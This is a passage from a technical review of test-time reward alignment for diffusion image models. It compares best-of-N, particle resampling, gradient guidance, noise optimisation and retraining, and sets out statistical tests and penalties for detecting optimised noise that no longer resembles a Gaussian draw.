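4. Continue to the end and return the image with the highest reward.

As k grows, the particles' distribution converges to the tilted distribution, but that does little to restrict the output here. The experiments use α = 0.1 and ImageReward, which Singhal and colleagues say ranges from −2 to 2, so the tilt favours the highest-scoring image over the lowest by a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

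The small number of particles is a much tighter limit. Each resampling step replaces a particle with one of k candidates. By the same argument as for best-of-N, this step can raise the chance that the particle ends in event A by at most a factor of k. Between resampling steps, the pretrained model denoises the particles, which leaves this chance unchanged on average. The experiments use four particles and resample five times, so no event becomes more than 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely, and the KL divergence is at most log 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats. Best-of-4 also runs four samplers, but its divergence is at most 0.64 nats.

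Being able to move the output further helps when the target is rare. To test a text diffusion model for dangerous behaviour, Singhal and colleagues used eight particles to raise its share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%. Best-of-8 could have raised it to 2.4% at most.

Particle methods need a sampler that adds fresh noise, because copies of a particle would otherwise all become the same image. *GLASS Flows* (2025) points out that most deployed models use deterministic sampling for efficiency, and that switching to a stochastic sampler makes generation slower and less effective.

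### Gradient guidance, alone and with particles

Gradient guidance pushes the latent towards a higher reward at every denoising step. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the exact correction, which in the notation used here is the gradient with respect to xₜ of

log of the average of exp(r(x₀)/α), over the images x₀ that could still develop from xₜ.

With this correction, an ideal sampler would produce the tilted distribution. Computing the average would require many complete generations at every step, so most methods use the reward of a single estimate, x̂₀. Early in sampling, x̂₀ is a blurred average of many possible images, so its reward is a poor predictor of the finished image's reward.

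As a result, guidance often raises the reward too little. Tang and colleagues tested loss-guided diffusion on Aesthetic Score in two settings and got averages of 5.34 and 5.22, slightly below the 5.37 of unoptimised images.

Guidance has no fixed cap on its drift, but with a stochastic sampler the user can estimate an upper bound during sampling. Suppose step t adds noise with standard deviation σₜ, and guidance shifts its mean by σₜ² · g, where g is the scaled reward gradient. The shift adds σₜ²‖g‖²/2 nats to the KL divergence between guided and unguided sampling. The sum over all steps, averaged over many guided runs, is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the finished guided and unguided images. If the sum grows too large, the user can weaken the guidance.

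Singhal and colleagues compared guidance with sampling methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using ImageReward as the reward. Guidance raised ImageReward from 0.19 to 0.67, but an earlier version of the human preference score HPSv2 stayed at 0.245, and GenEval accuracy rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. Best-of-4 raised ImageReward by a similar amount, to 0.74, but also raised the preference score to 0.265 and GenEval accuracy to 0.52. This suggests that guidance gained most of its reward through changes that the other two metrics don't measure. FK Steering reached 0.90 on ImageReward and 0.55 on GenEval in less than half the time guidance took.

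*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces DAS, which combines gradients with particles. The gradient shifts each particle, and resampling then corrects for the shift. Each particle's weight includes the density of its last move under the pretrained sampler divided by the density under the guided one. This ratio lowers the weight of a particle that the gradient has pushed somewhere the pretrained sampler would rarely go.

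The correction is exact only with infinitely many particles. With only a few, all of them may be poor samples, and resampling can only choose among them. DAS therefore uses tempering, which multiplies the reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, so the gradient is weak while x̂₀ is still inaccurate. When Kim and colleagues optimised Aesthetic Score without tempering, the held-out ImageReward was low even with 32 particles. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for both Aesthetic Score and ImageReward to be high.

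### Optimising the noise or the weights

Noise optimisation has no comparable correction. Without a penalty, only the step size and the number of steps limit how far the noise moves. One Adam step can move the stochastic sampler's full noise vector by about 9. If the shift were the same for every starting point, the KL divergence of the noise after that step would be 9²/2 ≈ 41 nats. The shift actually depends on the starting point, so the true divergence could be larger or smaller.

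*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* optimises the vector that represents an empty prompt. Many samplers compare the network's prediction for this vector with its prediction for the actual prompt. The paper claims that optimising this vector instead of the noise prevents reward hacking, because text vectors encode meaning whereas noise can hold meaningless patterns. This may rule out some shortcuts, but it does not bound how far the output can drift, since the optimised vector may be unlike any text the network has seen.

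Retraining changes the network's weights. AlignProp does this by backpropagating the reward through the sampler, while DDPO uses reinforcement learning, which needs the reward's value but not its gradient. Neither method's basic objective limits how far the output drifts from the pretrained distribution. Testing the noise can't detect this drift, because a retrained model still starts from fresh Gaussian noise.

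A KL penalty can limit how far a retrained model drifts, but the images may still lose variety. Suppose the tilted distribution consists of two equally likely kinds of picture, and the retrained model produces only one. The divergence from the retrained model to the tilted distribution is then log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so the objective penalises the missing kind only slightly. Kim and colleagues blame this tendency for the poor variety and low held-out scores they saw in AlignProp even with a KL penalty. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) also cites unreliable gradients from the reward model as a cause.

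### Comparing the rewards

Tang and colleagues compared several of these methods on Aesthetic Score with Stable Diffusion v1.5. Their noise optimisation included a penalty on atypical noise.

| Method | Time on one graphics card | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2 seconds per image | 5.37 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes per image | 6.53 |
| Noise optimisation | 1 minute per image | 5.75 |
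| Noise optimisation | 3 minutes per image | 7.20 |
| Noise optimisation | longest run; high rewards take about 3–5 minutes | 8.59 |
| DDPO | about 56 hours of retraining | 7.18 |
| AlignProp | about 12 hours of retraining | 8.94 |

At 2 seconds per image, best-of-N could draw about 300 images in 10 minutes, which limits its divergence from the pretrained distribution to about 4.7 nats. If the scores of ordinary images follow a bell curve, the best of 300 lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. The gain of 1.16 then implies that the scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4.

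On this scale, 8.59 is 8 standard deviations above the average. Raising the mean of a bell curve by 8 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 8²/2 = 32 nats, whatever the method. Best-of-N would need about 10¹⁵ images to find one with that score. The real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the mean, but both noise optimisation and AlignProp must have moved the output much further than best-of-N did.

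The table doesn't show how much of the gain is real, because these methods were optimising Aesthetic Score itself. An image can reach 8.59 by looking better or by exploiting the score's errors.

Kim and colleagues treated Aesthetic Score as an unknown function that each method could query only 1,024 times. One version of SEIKO, which retrains the weights, scored 6.88, slightly higher than the matching version of DAS at 6.77. But SEIKO's images had an average ImageReward of −0.31, compared with 1.25 for DAS, and SEIKO distorted the features of the animals it was asked to draw.

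Judging such gains therefore requires held-out metrics, but people should also look at the images in case the reward models share a flaw.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how often the pretrained model already produces what the user wants, which the user can estimate by generating a hundred images and counting the good ones. If a fraction p are good, about 3/p draws give a 95% chance of at least one good image. At 2 seconds per image, a target that appears once in 20 draws takes 60 images, or two minutes. One that appears once in 100 draws takes ten minutes, and one that appears once in 10,000 takes about 17 hours.

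Best-of-N is enough when the time needed to draw N samples is acceptable. It needs no gradient, and there is a known limit on how far it drifts from the pretrained distribution. The smallest N that reaches the target is best, because a larger N makes it more likely that a sample wins through an error in the reward model. If the reward is unreliable, an ensemble of rewards or a softer selection rule makes better use of the same samples.

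For rarer targets, the next method to try is resampling with the pretrained model's own denoising steps. There is still a cap on how far it can move the output. It works well if the reward of an unfinished image predicts the reward of the finished one, but it won't help much when the rewarded feature appears only in the last few steps.

Gradients are worth the risk when the target is too rare for either method and the reward is accurate for such images. DAS is a reasonable first choice if the sampler is stochastic. Noise optimisation suits a user who wants a few images and can wait minutes for each. Retraining makes sense only for generating thousands of images with the same reward. The user should check the outputs of any of these methods against held-out metrics and, with noise optimisation, should also test the noise as it changes.

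For example, a user may want a black duck on a pale background. If one image in 50 already qualifies, generating 150 images will probably be enough. But Tang and colleagues cite a report that prompting alone can't produce extremely bright or dark backgrounds, so a completely white background may justify using gradients to optimise brightness, provided someone checks that the duck is still black.

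## Testing whether optimised noise still resembles a Gaussian draw

A user can test z at any point in a run without looking at the image. Each test computes a number from z and the probability that fresh Gaussian noise would give a value at least as extreme. A tiny probability is strong evidence that z has left the typical set. The tests differ in which departures they can detect. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use a single Stable Diffusion latent, with n = 16,384 components.

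### The norm

The simplest test statistic is the distance of the squared norm from its mean, in standard deviations:

(‖z‖² − n) / √(2n).

It falls outside ±4 about once in 16,000 draws.

This test can miss vectors that don't resemble a Gaussian draw because, as Hwang and colleagues make explicit, the norm depends only on the average squared component. The density of the norm r is proportional to rⁿ⁻¹ · exp(−r²/2), which peaks at r² = n − 1, where the squared components average 1 − 1/n. A vector in which every component equals 1 has a norm of exactly 128 and passes, as does a vector with 128 in one component and zeros everywhere else.

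### Mean and covariance of subvectors

Tang and colleagues designed a test that also measures the mean of the components and the correlations between them. It has five steps:

1. Cut z into m subvectors z₁, …, zₘ of length k, so that n = m · k. With k = 2, a latent gives 8,192 pairs.
2. Average the subvectors and take the length of the result: M₁(z) = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖.
3. Compare their covariance with the identity matrix: M₂(z) = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖. The norm here is the largest absolute eigenvalue.
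4. Convert M₁ and M₂ into upper bounds, p₁ and p₂, on the probability that fresh noise would exceed them.
5. Shuffle the components of z at random and repeat, for 100 different shuffles. The indicator P(z) is the smallest p₁ or p₂ found.

The correct bounds are

p₁(M) = min{2 · exp(−mM²/(2k)), 1}

p₂(M) = min{2 · exp(−m · d²/2), 1}, where d = max{√(1 + M) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}.

The formula for p₂ comes from a standard result on Gaussian covariance. With probability at least 1 − 2 · exp(−m · d²/2), M₂ is at most 2ε + ε², where ε = √(k/m) + d. Setting M = 2ε + ε² gives 1 + M = (1 + ε)², and solving for d gives the expression above. The term √(k/m) allows for sampling error, since the sample covariance of m subvectors is never exactly I, even in fresh noise.

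The 2024 version of the paper prints "max" instead of the outer "min" in both bounds. As printed, p₁, p₂ and P(z) could never be less than 1, so the near-zero values that the paper reports would be impossible. The text also describes z as being in a low-probability region if both p₁ and p₂ are low. But P(z) is the smaller of the two, so one low value is enough, which is the right rule for cases such as the all-zero vector.

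### Two worked examples

Suppose an optimiser adds 0.05 to every component of a typical latent. The squared norm rises by about 16,384 × 0.05² ≈ 41, which is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so the norm test detects nothing. The average pair moves to about (0.05, 0.05), so M₁ ≈ 0.0707 and M₁² ≈ 0.005. Then

p₁ = 2 · exp(−8,192 × 0.005 / 4) = 2 · exp(−10.24) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵.

The exact value depends on the starting noise, because the average of a fresh latent is not exactly zero. The bound is also loose. For k = 2, fresh noise exceeds M with probability exactly exp(−mM²/2), about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ here.

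For the all-zero vector, M₁ = 0 and p₁ = 1, so it passes the mean test perfectly. Its covariance matrix is zero, so M₂ = ‖−I‖ = 1. With √(k/m) = 1/64,

d = 1.4142 − 1 − 0.0156 ≈ 0.3986

p₂ = 2 · exp(−8,192 × 0.3986² / 2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁸³.

If a vector had to fail both tests, the all-zero vector would count as typical.

P(z) should not replace the norm test, because p₂ is a weak test of overall scale. Multiplying a latent by 1.05 raises its norm from 128 to 134.4, nine standard deviations above the mean. If the latent's covariance was exactly I before scaling, M₂ becomes 0.1025 and p₂ falls only to 0.016.

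The result also depends on how much of the noise is tested at once. With the shift of 0.02 in every one of the stochastic sampler's 50 steps, testing a single step gives p₁ ≈ 0.39, while testing all steps together gives about 5 × 10⁻³⁶. A shift of 0.05 in only one step gives 7 × 10⁻⁵ for that step but becomes too small to detect when averaged over all 50. Detecting both kinds of shift therefore requires testing each step separately as well as the whole vector.

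### Choosing k and reading P(z)

Tang and colleagues recommend k = 2. With k = 1 each subvector is a single number, so there are no correlations to measure. With a large k there are too few subvectors for the bounds to be accurate. At k = 64, for example, a latent gives only 256 subvectors, and √(k/m) = 0.5. This exceeds the 0.414 that the all-zero vector contributes to d, so the all-zero vector gets d = 0 and p₂ = 1 and passes the test.

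P(z) is the lowest of 200 bounds, so it is not itself a probability. A normal approximation to the shuffled averages suggests that fresh noise usually has a P(z) of about 0.3 at k = 2, and about 3% of fresh draws fall below 0.05. A user can check these figures, or calibrate any other test, by computing the statistic on a thousand fresh noise vectors and seeing where the optimised vector ranks among them.

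### How the indicator performed

On the ring model, P(z) separated the original samples from those that optimisation had moved off the ring. This is an easy test because it compares only untouched noise with heavily optimised noise.

Tang and colleagues also computed P(z) for the two artificial noise vectors that had produced poor images on Stable Diffusion v1.5. P(z) was about zero for the all-zero vector, as the calculation above predicts, and they report that the repeated-quarter vector also fell in a low-probability region. A fresh draw had a reasonably large P(z).

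During brightness optimisation, P(z) and the CLIP score both tend to fall as the number of steps grows, so their agreement is weak evidence that P(z) can identify the spoiled images at a given step. Comparing many images after the same number of steps would be a better test.

In the black duck run, P(z) took about 20 steps to approach zero, which suggests that it responds to only a small part of the optimiser's changes to the noise. If Tang and colleagues computed it over the noise of all 50 denoising steps, a shift of 0.005 in the overall mean would have pushed it below 0.01. Adam could have moved each component by about 0.15 by step 15. If so, most of that movement must have cancelled out in the average.

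### What random permutations remove

Gaussian noise stays Gaussian after any reordering, so if some ordering of z looks improbable, z itself is improbable. This justifies shuffling z, but random shuffles almost never produce the ordering that would expose a pattern.

To see this, take any statistic S and let S̄(z) be its average over all reorderings Π of z:

S̄(z) = average over Π of S(Πz).

Now let Q be the permutation that sorts z from its lowest value to its highest. The same average for the sorted vector is

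S̄(Qz) = average over Π of S(ΠQz).

As Π runs through all permutations, ΠQ also takes each permutation exactly once, so the two averages are equal. S̄ therefore depends only on which values z contains and how often each occurs. The same argument applies to the minimum over 100 random permutations, so P(z) and P(Qz) have the same distribution, although their values vary with the shuffles.

Sorted Gaussian noise therefore scores like fresh noise. The values in a latent made from it rise steadily from about −4 to about 4. If the computer stores the latent one channel after another, the first of its four channels contains only the lowest quarter of the values.

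For k = 2, it is possible to work out what remains after shuffling. Let a be the average of the first components of the pairs, b the average of the second components, and z̄ the average of all components. Since a + b = 2z̄,

M₁² = a² + b² = 2z̄² + (a − b)²/2.

Shuffling leaves the first term unchanged but makes the second depend on the random permutation. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix vary around the mean square of z, and the off-diagonal entry around approximately z̄². So P(z) mainly tests the mean and the mean square. It can also detect a few very large values, because they make the mean squares of the two halves differ. But it no longer measures correlations between particular components, which the covariance was meant to capture.

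The table shows the test results for several vectors. "Stored order" means that p₁ and p₂ were computed once, without shuffling, with the latent stored row by row and one channel after another. The values of P(z) are typical for 100 random permutations and are based partly on the normal approximation.

| Noise vector | Squared norm, in standard deviations from its mean | Smaller of p₁ and p₂ in stored order | P(z) |
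|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | usually within ±2 | usually 1 | about 0.3 |
| Fresh noise plus 0.05 everywhere | shifted by 0.23 | about 7 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| All zeros | −90 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸³ | 5 × 10⁻²⁸³ |
| One component of 128, the rest zero | 0 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸³ | 5 × 10⁻²⁸³ |
| Checkerboard of +1 and −1 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸³ | about 0.3 |
| Sorted noise | usually within ±2 | practically 0 | about 0.3 |
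| One quarter repeated four times | usually within ±4 | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |

The checkerboard fails in stored order because neighbouring components always have opposite signs, which makes M₂ equal to 1. Shuffling turns it into a random sequence of +1 and −1 with mean 0 and mean square 1, so it passes.

The last row is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' result for the repeated quarter. After a random shuffle, only 1.5 of the 8,192 pairs, on average, contain two copies of the same component. The repetition doubles the usual spread of the overall mean, but P(z) should still fall below 0.01 for only about 7% of such vectors. Their single example may have been one of these, or they may have used different settings for it. Placing each component next to its copy would give M₂ ≈ 1 and make p₂ practically zero.

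Choosing some of the orderings deliberately would solve much of the problem. A user can pair each component with its neighbour to the right or below, or with the component at the same position in another channel or in the next step's noise. Each of these orderings takes no more compute than a random shuffle.

### The power spectrum

Even in stored order, k = 2 measures only the correlation between adjacent components. The power spectrum covers every distance at once. It comes from the discrete Fourier transform, which writes z as a sum of waves. The power at frequency f is

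S_f = |Σⱼ zⱼ · exp(−2πifj/n)|² / n.

Hwang and colleagues prove that for fresh noise, √S_f has density 2r · exp(−r²) at all but two frequencies. S_f therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. A latent has 8,191 such frequencies, so the chance that S_f exceeds t at one or more of them is at most 8,191 · e⁻ᵗ.

Suppose an optimiser adds a slow wave of amplitude 0.1 to the noise z. The mean stays the same, and the squared norm rises by less than half a standard deviation. The covariance of adjacent components rises by 0.005, which is less than its usual sampling error. But the power at the wave's frequency rises by n × 0.1²/4 ≈ 41, and the probability that fresh noise reaches that value at any frequency is about 10⁻¹⁴.

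The spectrum also easily detects the repeated quarter, because a vector that repeats itself four times has zero power at three quarters of the frequencies and four times the usual power at the rest. More generally, the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlations at all distances. If the spectrum is flat, those correlations vanish, and Hwang and colleagues show that M₂ must then also be close to zero.

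However, they randomly shuffle z before computing the spectrum so that the result doesn't depend on the order of the components. Shuffling spreads the energy of the slow wave over all frequencies, so the peak disappears. To detect patterns, a user has to compute the spectrum in stored order or apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform to each channel.

The spectrum doesn't include the phases of the waves, which determine where their peaks lie. Suppose we take the Fourier transform of fresh noise, keep the size of every wave, and set all the phases to zero. The waves then all peak at the first component, which grows to about 0.886 × 128 ≈ 113, while the others become small. This vector has the same spectrum as the original noise and passes any test based only on the spectrum. A histogram of its values would reveal the problem, so the values need to be tested as well. Hwang and colleagues combine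 the spectrum with the mean and the mean square, but warn that a low value of their combined measure doesn't guarantee that a latent is Gaussian.

### Local statistics at several scales

The mean, covariance and spectrum summarise the noise using averages, squares and products. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?*, by Chang, Lascheit and colleagues, compares whole distributions instead. It estimates the density of the individual values in the latent by placing a narrow bell curve on each value and averaging the curves, then estimates the joint density of neighbouring pairs in the same way. For fresh noise, the values should follow a standard Gaussian, and the pairs a two-dimensional Gaussian with no correlation. The KL divergence from these targets, written D₁ for single values and D₂ for pairs, measures the departure.

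Adding up the pair divergences would overstate the total, because each position on a grid belongs to four pairs. A method from statistical physics, the Bethe approximation, corrects for the overlap by subtracting three single-value divergences for each position. Since a grid has about two pairs per position, the estimate per position is

2 · D₂ − 3 · D₁.

If the positions are independent, D₂ = 2 · D₁ and the expression reduces to D₁, as it should. Chang and colleagues tested the correction on 32 × 32 Gaussian fields whose exact divergence they could calculate. Single values alone underestimated the divergence by 22 to 27%, and uncorrected pairs gave more than three times the exact value. The corrected estimate was within about 5% of it.

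To detect broader patterns, they repeat the computation on smaller versions of the latent, made by averaging each 2 × 2 block and multiplying the result by 2. Fresh noise keeps a variance of 1, while a broad pattern doubles in strength each time. For example, a shift of 0.05 becomes 0.1 at half resolution and 0.2 at quarter resolution, so its single-value divergence grows from 0.00125 to 0.005 and then to 0.02.

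Chang and colleagues show the value of these extra statistics by starting with a checkerboard latent and changing it by gradient steps until chosen statistics matched those of Gaussian noise. The table gives the pair divergence D₂ at each resolution after these steps. They did not optimise the statistics at one-eighth resolution in any run.

| Statistics matched | Full resolution | Half | Quarter | Eighth |
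|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the original checkerboard | 1.740 | 3.016 | 8.770 | 32.511 |
| Single values, full resolution only | 0.002 | 0.563 | 3.876 | 17.113 |
| Single values, first three resolutions | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.477 |
| Values and pairs, first three resolutions | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.202 |
| The same with the Bethe correction | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| Nothing to match: one sample of random noise | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.034 |

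Matching only single values at full resolution made the latent's values look Gaussian but left the larger-scale pattern in place. At quarter resolution, the divergence was about 200 times that of random noise. Matching single values at three resolutions did much better, because each value at a lower resolution is an average of neighbours and so contains information about their correlations. But the divergence at one-eighth resolution was still 14 times that of random noise. Matching pairs with the Bethe correction brought the divergence close to that of the random sample.

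Several optimised latents also have lower divergences than the random sample at the resolutions they matched. A real draw has sampling error, which an optimiser can remove. If that random sample is representative, such a close match is unusual, so a test should flag divergences that are too low as well as those that are too high.

The checkerboard is a single, artificial example, and results vary with the starting pattern. The full method failed when Chang and colleagues started from the latent of a picture of a bat with no noise added. The optimised latent kept some long-range structure and produced a degraded image. They consider such an extreme start unlikely in practice.

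Comparing neighbouring values within each channel also can't detect copying between channels. If a four-channel latent is stored channel by channel, repeating one quarter of it four times produces four identical channels, each of which is ordinary noise on its own. In a separate evaluation, Chang and colleagues therefore also measured how independent the channels were and how regular the phases were. They checked whether each measurement fell within three standard deviations of the mean for fresh noise.

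### No finite list of tests is complete

An optimiser can still move the noise somewhat without failing any of these tests. For example, it could replace z with z + 8u, where u is a second noise vector, drawn independently of z and scaled to length 1. Each component of u is typically smaller than 0.01 in magnitude.

The squared norm rises by about 64, or a third of a standard deviation. Because u looks like faint random noise, the sum still has a bell-shaped histogram, an ordinary spectrum and no local patterns. But the component of z in the direction of u rises from about 0 to about 8, and the probability of drawing a component that large is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Only a test of that direction would detect the change.

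An optimiser moves the noise in whatever direction raises the reward, and a list of general tests may not check that direction. If the reward increased linearly along u and depended on nothing else, z + 8u would score about 8 standard deviations above the average. Noise optimisation raised Aesthetic Score by about that much, according to the rough bell-curve estimate given earlier.

Adding a test for u would detect this change but leave the other directions untested. Testing every direction would make all vectors fail, including fresh noise, because any latent z has a component of about 128 in its own direction, z/‖z‖. The probability of such a value in a direction chosen beforehand is practically zero. Whether a vector is typical therefore always depends on which properties the user chose to test in advance.

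A failed test is strong evidence that the noise has become atypical, but a pass rules out only the departures that the test can detect. A pass is even weaker evidence if the objective included the test. In the checkerboard runs, the sample looked like noise at the resolutions the optimiser had matched, and the remaining structure showed up only at the resolution left out. A user who adds a noise penalty to the objective should therefore hold out at least one statistic to check the result.

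## Penalising atypical noise

The tests detect when the noise has become atypical, but they don't stop the optimiser from making it so. A noise penalty discourages this during the run. The user adds a term to the reward, weighted by γ, that falls when the noise z stops resembling a Gaussian draw. A gradient step that makes z less typical then improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than it lowers the weighted term.

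### Why the log-density fails

The obvious candidate is the log-density of z, which is −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. The objective becomes

r(M(z)) − γ‖z‖²/2.

The gradient of the second term is −γz, so each step shrinks z towards the all-zero vector, which has the highest density but is very atypical.

Chang and colleagues calculate the effect without any reward by finding the vector y that minimises ‖z − y‖²/2 + λ‖y‖²/2, which balances closeness to the original noise z against density. The solution is y = z/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.1, the norm of a typical latent falls from 128 to about 116, more than 16 standard deviations below the mean.

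Maximising the objective above removes all the random noise that the denoiser needs, as a linear reward shows. Suppose the reward rises with slope g along a unit vector u and depends on nothing else. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(r/γ) gives the tilted distribution, which is a standard Gaussian with its mean moved to (g/γ)u. A typical draw is fresh noise plus (g/γ)u. But the objective is γ times the logarithm of the tilted density, so maximising it gives the mode, which has the correct shift of (g/γ)u but no fresh noise.

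### The norm likelihood

One solution is to use the log-density of the norm instead of the log-density of the vector:

K(z) = (n − 1) · log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2.

K is highest when the norm ‖z‖ is about √n, which is 128 for a Stable Diffusion latent, and falls by roughly (‖z‖ − 128)² on either side. Samuel and colleagues proposed K, and Ben-Hamu and colleagues also used it. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) applied it to generators that produce an image in a single denoising step.

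The gradient of K is ((n − 1)/‖z‖² − 1) · z, which always points along z or directly against it. The penalty can therefore only lengthen or shorten the noise vector, not remove a pattern from it. With the linear reward, the best vector now points along u and has a norm slightly above 128. The norm looks normal, but the random part has disappeared again.

A less extreme change also receives almost no penalty. Suppose the optimiser adds 0.1 to every component in two of the latent's four channels and subtracts 0.1 from every component in the other two. As with a uniform shift of 0.1, the KL divergence is 82 nats but the norm barely rises, so K falls by only about 0.4. For comparison, fresh draws are on average 0.5 below the maximum of K because their norms vary.

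ReNO also limits how far the noise moves by running only 50 gradient steps, clipping large gradients and optimising a weighted sum of four rewards: HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the CLIP score. For the one-step generator SD-Turbo, optimising the CLIP score alone lowered Aesthetic Score from 5.65 to 5.48, while optimising all four rewards raised it slightly, to 5.70. The combination also raised GenEval accuracy from 0.49 to 0.62. GenEval is a fairly independent check because it uses an object detector.

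These results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much the norm penalty contributes. Eyring and colleagues also found that optimised images from different seeds varied more than unoptimised ones. They suggest that the optimisation adds structure to the noise, and the norm penalty would allow this.

### A Gaussian fitted to the values

Another penalty treats the n components as draws from a single Gaussian. It computes their mean z̄ and variance s², and then the KL divergence between that Gaussian and the standard one:

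penalty = −(n/2) · (z̄² + s² − log s² − 1).

This detects a uniform shift much better than the norm does. Adding 0.05 to every component gives a penalty of about 20 nats here, while K falls by only 0.03. But raising two channels by 0.1 and lowering the other two by the same amount leaves the mean at zero and increases the variance only to 1.01, so the penalty is again just 0.4.

Any vector with the right mean and variance passes, including sorted noise and a checkerboard of +1 and −1. A variant that also penalises the fourth moment would catch the checkerboard, because the average fourth power of its values is 1 rather than the Gaussian value of 3. Sorted noise would still pass, since the mean, variance and fourth moment don't depend on the order of the components.

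### Tang and colleagues' probability penalty

Tang and colleagues built their penalty from p₁ and p₂, the bounds on how likely fresh noise is to have a mean or covariance as extreme as that of z. They add

γ · average over Π of [log p₁(M₁(Πz)) + log p₂(M₂(Πz))],

where Π is a random shuffle of the components. They average over shuffles, instead of taking the lowest value as P(z) does, because the average is smoother to optimise.

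Each bound equals 1, its maximum, when the noise looks ordinary, so its logarithm is zero and adds no penalty. At k = 2, three quarters of fresh latents get no penalty from p₁ for a given shuffle. This is an advantage over the norm likelihood, which pushes every vector towards the same norm.

Tang and colleagues tested the penalty by optimising pictures of "black" animals for brightness and "white" animals for darkness, again over 1,000 random seeds. They used Adam with a step size of 0.01, γ = 1, k = 2 and 100 shuffles per gradient step. They checked whether the pictures still matched their prompts using the CLIP score and an image-text matching score from a multimodal language model.

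The reward rose slightly more slowly with the penalty, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout the run on both checks. P(z) also stayed higher, although this is weaker evidence because the penalty uses the same statistics. Slower optimisation alone would also help images keep matching their prompts, so the researchers compared pairs of images with almost the same reward. For "black rabbit" and "white chicken", the animal was more likely to lose its colour without the penalty. With the penalty, the optimiser could make the background purely white or black while the animal kept its colour. The report they cite on such backgrounds had achieved this only by retraining the model.

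This success is surprising, because the random shuffles discard most information about patterns. The large number of components may explain it. If every component has shifted by δ, the exponent in p₁ is nδ²/(2k). If the optimiser raises one of the four channels by 0.1, the overall mean moves by 0.025, and the exponent at k = 2 is only 2.6 for a single latent but about 128 for the noise of all 50 denoising steps together. If Tang and colleagues compute the penalty over all the noise at once, it strongly discourages any brightening that changes the overall mean. It would still miss opposite shifts in different channels that cancel out.

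They then optimised Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore in turn, using the other two as held-out metrics. For these runs they reduced γ to 0.1, because learned rewards are less likely to push samples out of distribution. The penalty made less difference here. When they optimised Aesthetic Score, it did not significantly affect the speed of optimisation, but it kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling.

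They varied three settings in the darkness experiment:

- Subvector length k: 2 and 10 worked better than 1, and 100 worked poorly.
- Number of shuffles: it made little difference once it was large enough, and they recommend 100.
- Weight γ: a larger value slowed the rise in reward but kept the images closer to the prompt.

Tang and colleagues attribute the poor results at k = 1 and k = 100 to the limits of the underlying test. But k also changes the strength of the penalty. For a uniform shift, the exponent is nδ²/(2k), so raising k from 2 to 100 at the same γ makes the exponent 50 times smaller. Part of the apparent effect of k may therefore be due to the change in penalty strength.

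### Moments and the power spectrum

Hwang and colleagues penalise three quantities, after shuffling z:

- L₁ = |z̄|
- L₂ = |√(average of zᵢ²) − 1|
- L_power = the average, over groups of 16 frequencies, of |mean of √S_f in the group − 0.875|

Here S_f is the power at frequency f. The optimiser subtracts a multiple of L₁ + L₂ + 25 · L_power from the reward.

The frequencies are grouped to avoid the same mistake as with the log-density. For fresh noise, √S_f has a mean of 0.886 and a standard deviation of 0.46, but its density peaks at 0.707. A penalty based on the log-density of each √S_f would pull every value to 0.707 and remove the natural variation. The mean of √S_f over 16 frequencies has a standard deviation of only about 0.12, so fixing that mean at one value removes less variation.

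Grouping doesn't remove the problem entirely. The weighted power term is about 2.3 for fresh noise but zero when every frequency has √S_f = 0.875, so the optimiser can still lower it by making the spectrum unnaturally even.

Hwang and colleagues compared the penalties by optimising each one without a reward, starting from a checkerboard latent for FLUX. After 10,000 steps, strong traces of the checkerboard remained with the norm, fitted-Gaussian and fourth-moment penalties. Tang and colleagues' penalty removed more of it, but the pattern was still visible and the image had unnatural textures. Hwang and colleagues' own penalty produced noise with no visible pattern and a clean image, in about a fiftieth of the time Tang and colleagues' penalty took.

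The optimiser must have broken up the checkerboard through the randomness of the individual shuffles, which move equal components by different amounts. Averaged over all shuffles, either of these two penalties would treat every position in the latent alike, so components with equal values would have equal gradients. All the +1 components would then move together, as would all the −1 components, and the pattern would survive. The shuffled penalty therefore seems to work partly by adding fresh noise while L₁ and L₂ keep the mean and the scale correct. Averaging 100 shuffles would reduce this randomness, which may be why Tang and colleagues' penalty was less effective in the test.

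Chang and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation. They varied the learning rate and recorded whether the latent settled or kept changing between steps. Hwang and colleagues' penalty gave its best results at a learning rate of 0.1, where the latent had not settled.

### The multi-scale entropy penalty

Chang and colleagues' penalty keeps the components in their original positions. It turns the divergences D₁ and D₂, which compare the single values and neighbouring pairs in the latent with Gaussian ones, into a quantity that an optimiser can reduce:

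1. Collect all the single values in the latent, and all the pairs of neighbouring values.
2. Estimate the density of each collection from averaged bell curves, as in the test. For 16,384 single values, each curve has a standard deviation of about 0.14.
3. Compute the entropy, which is minus the average logarithm of the estimated density at the items. It is high when the values are spread out.
4. Compute the cross-entropy, which is minus the average logarithm of the standard Gaussian density at the same items.
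5. Subtract the entropy from the cross-entropy. This gives D₁ for the single values and D₂ for the pairs.
6. Combine D₁ and D₂ with the Bethe correction for overlapping pairs.
7. Repeat the computation at half and quarter resolution.
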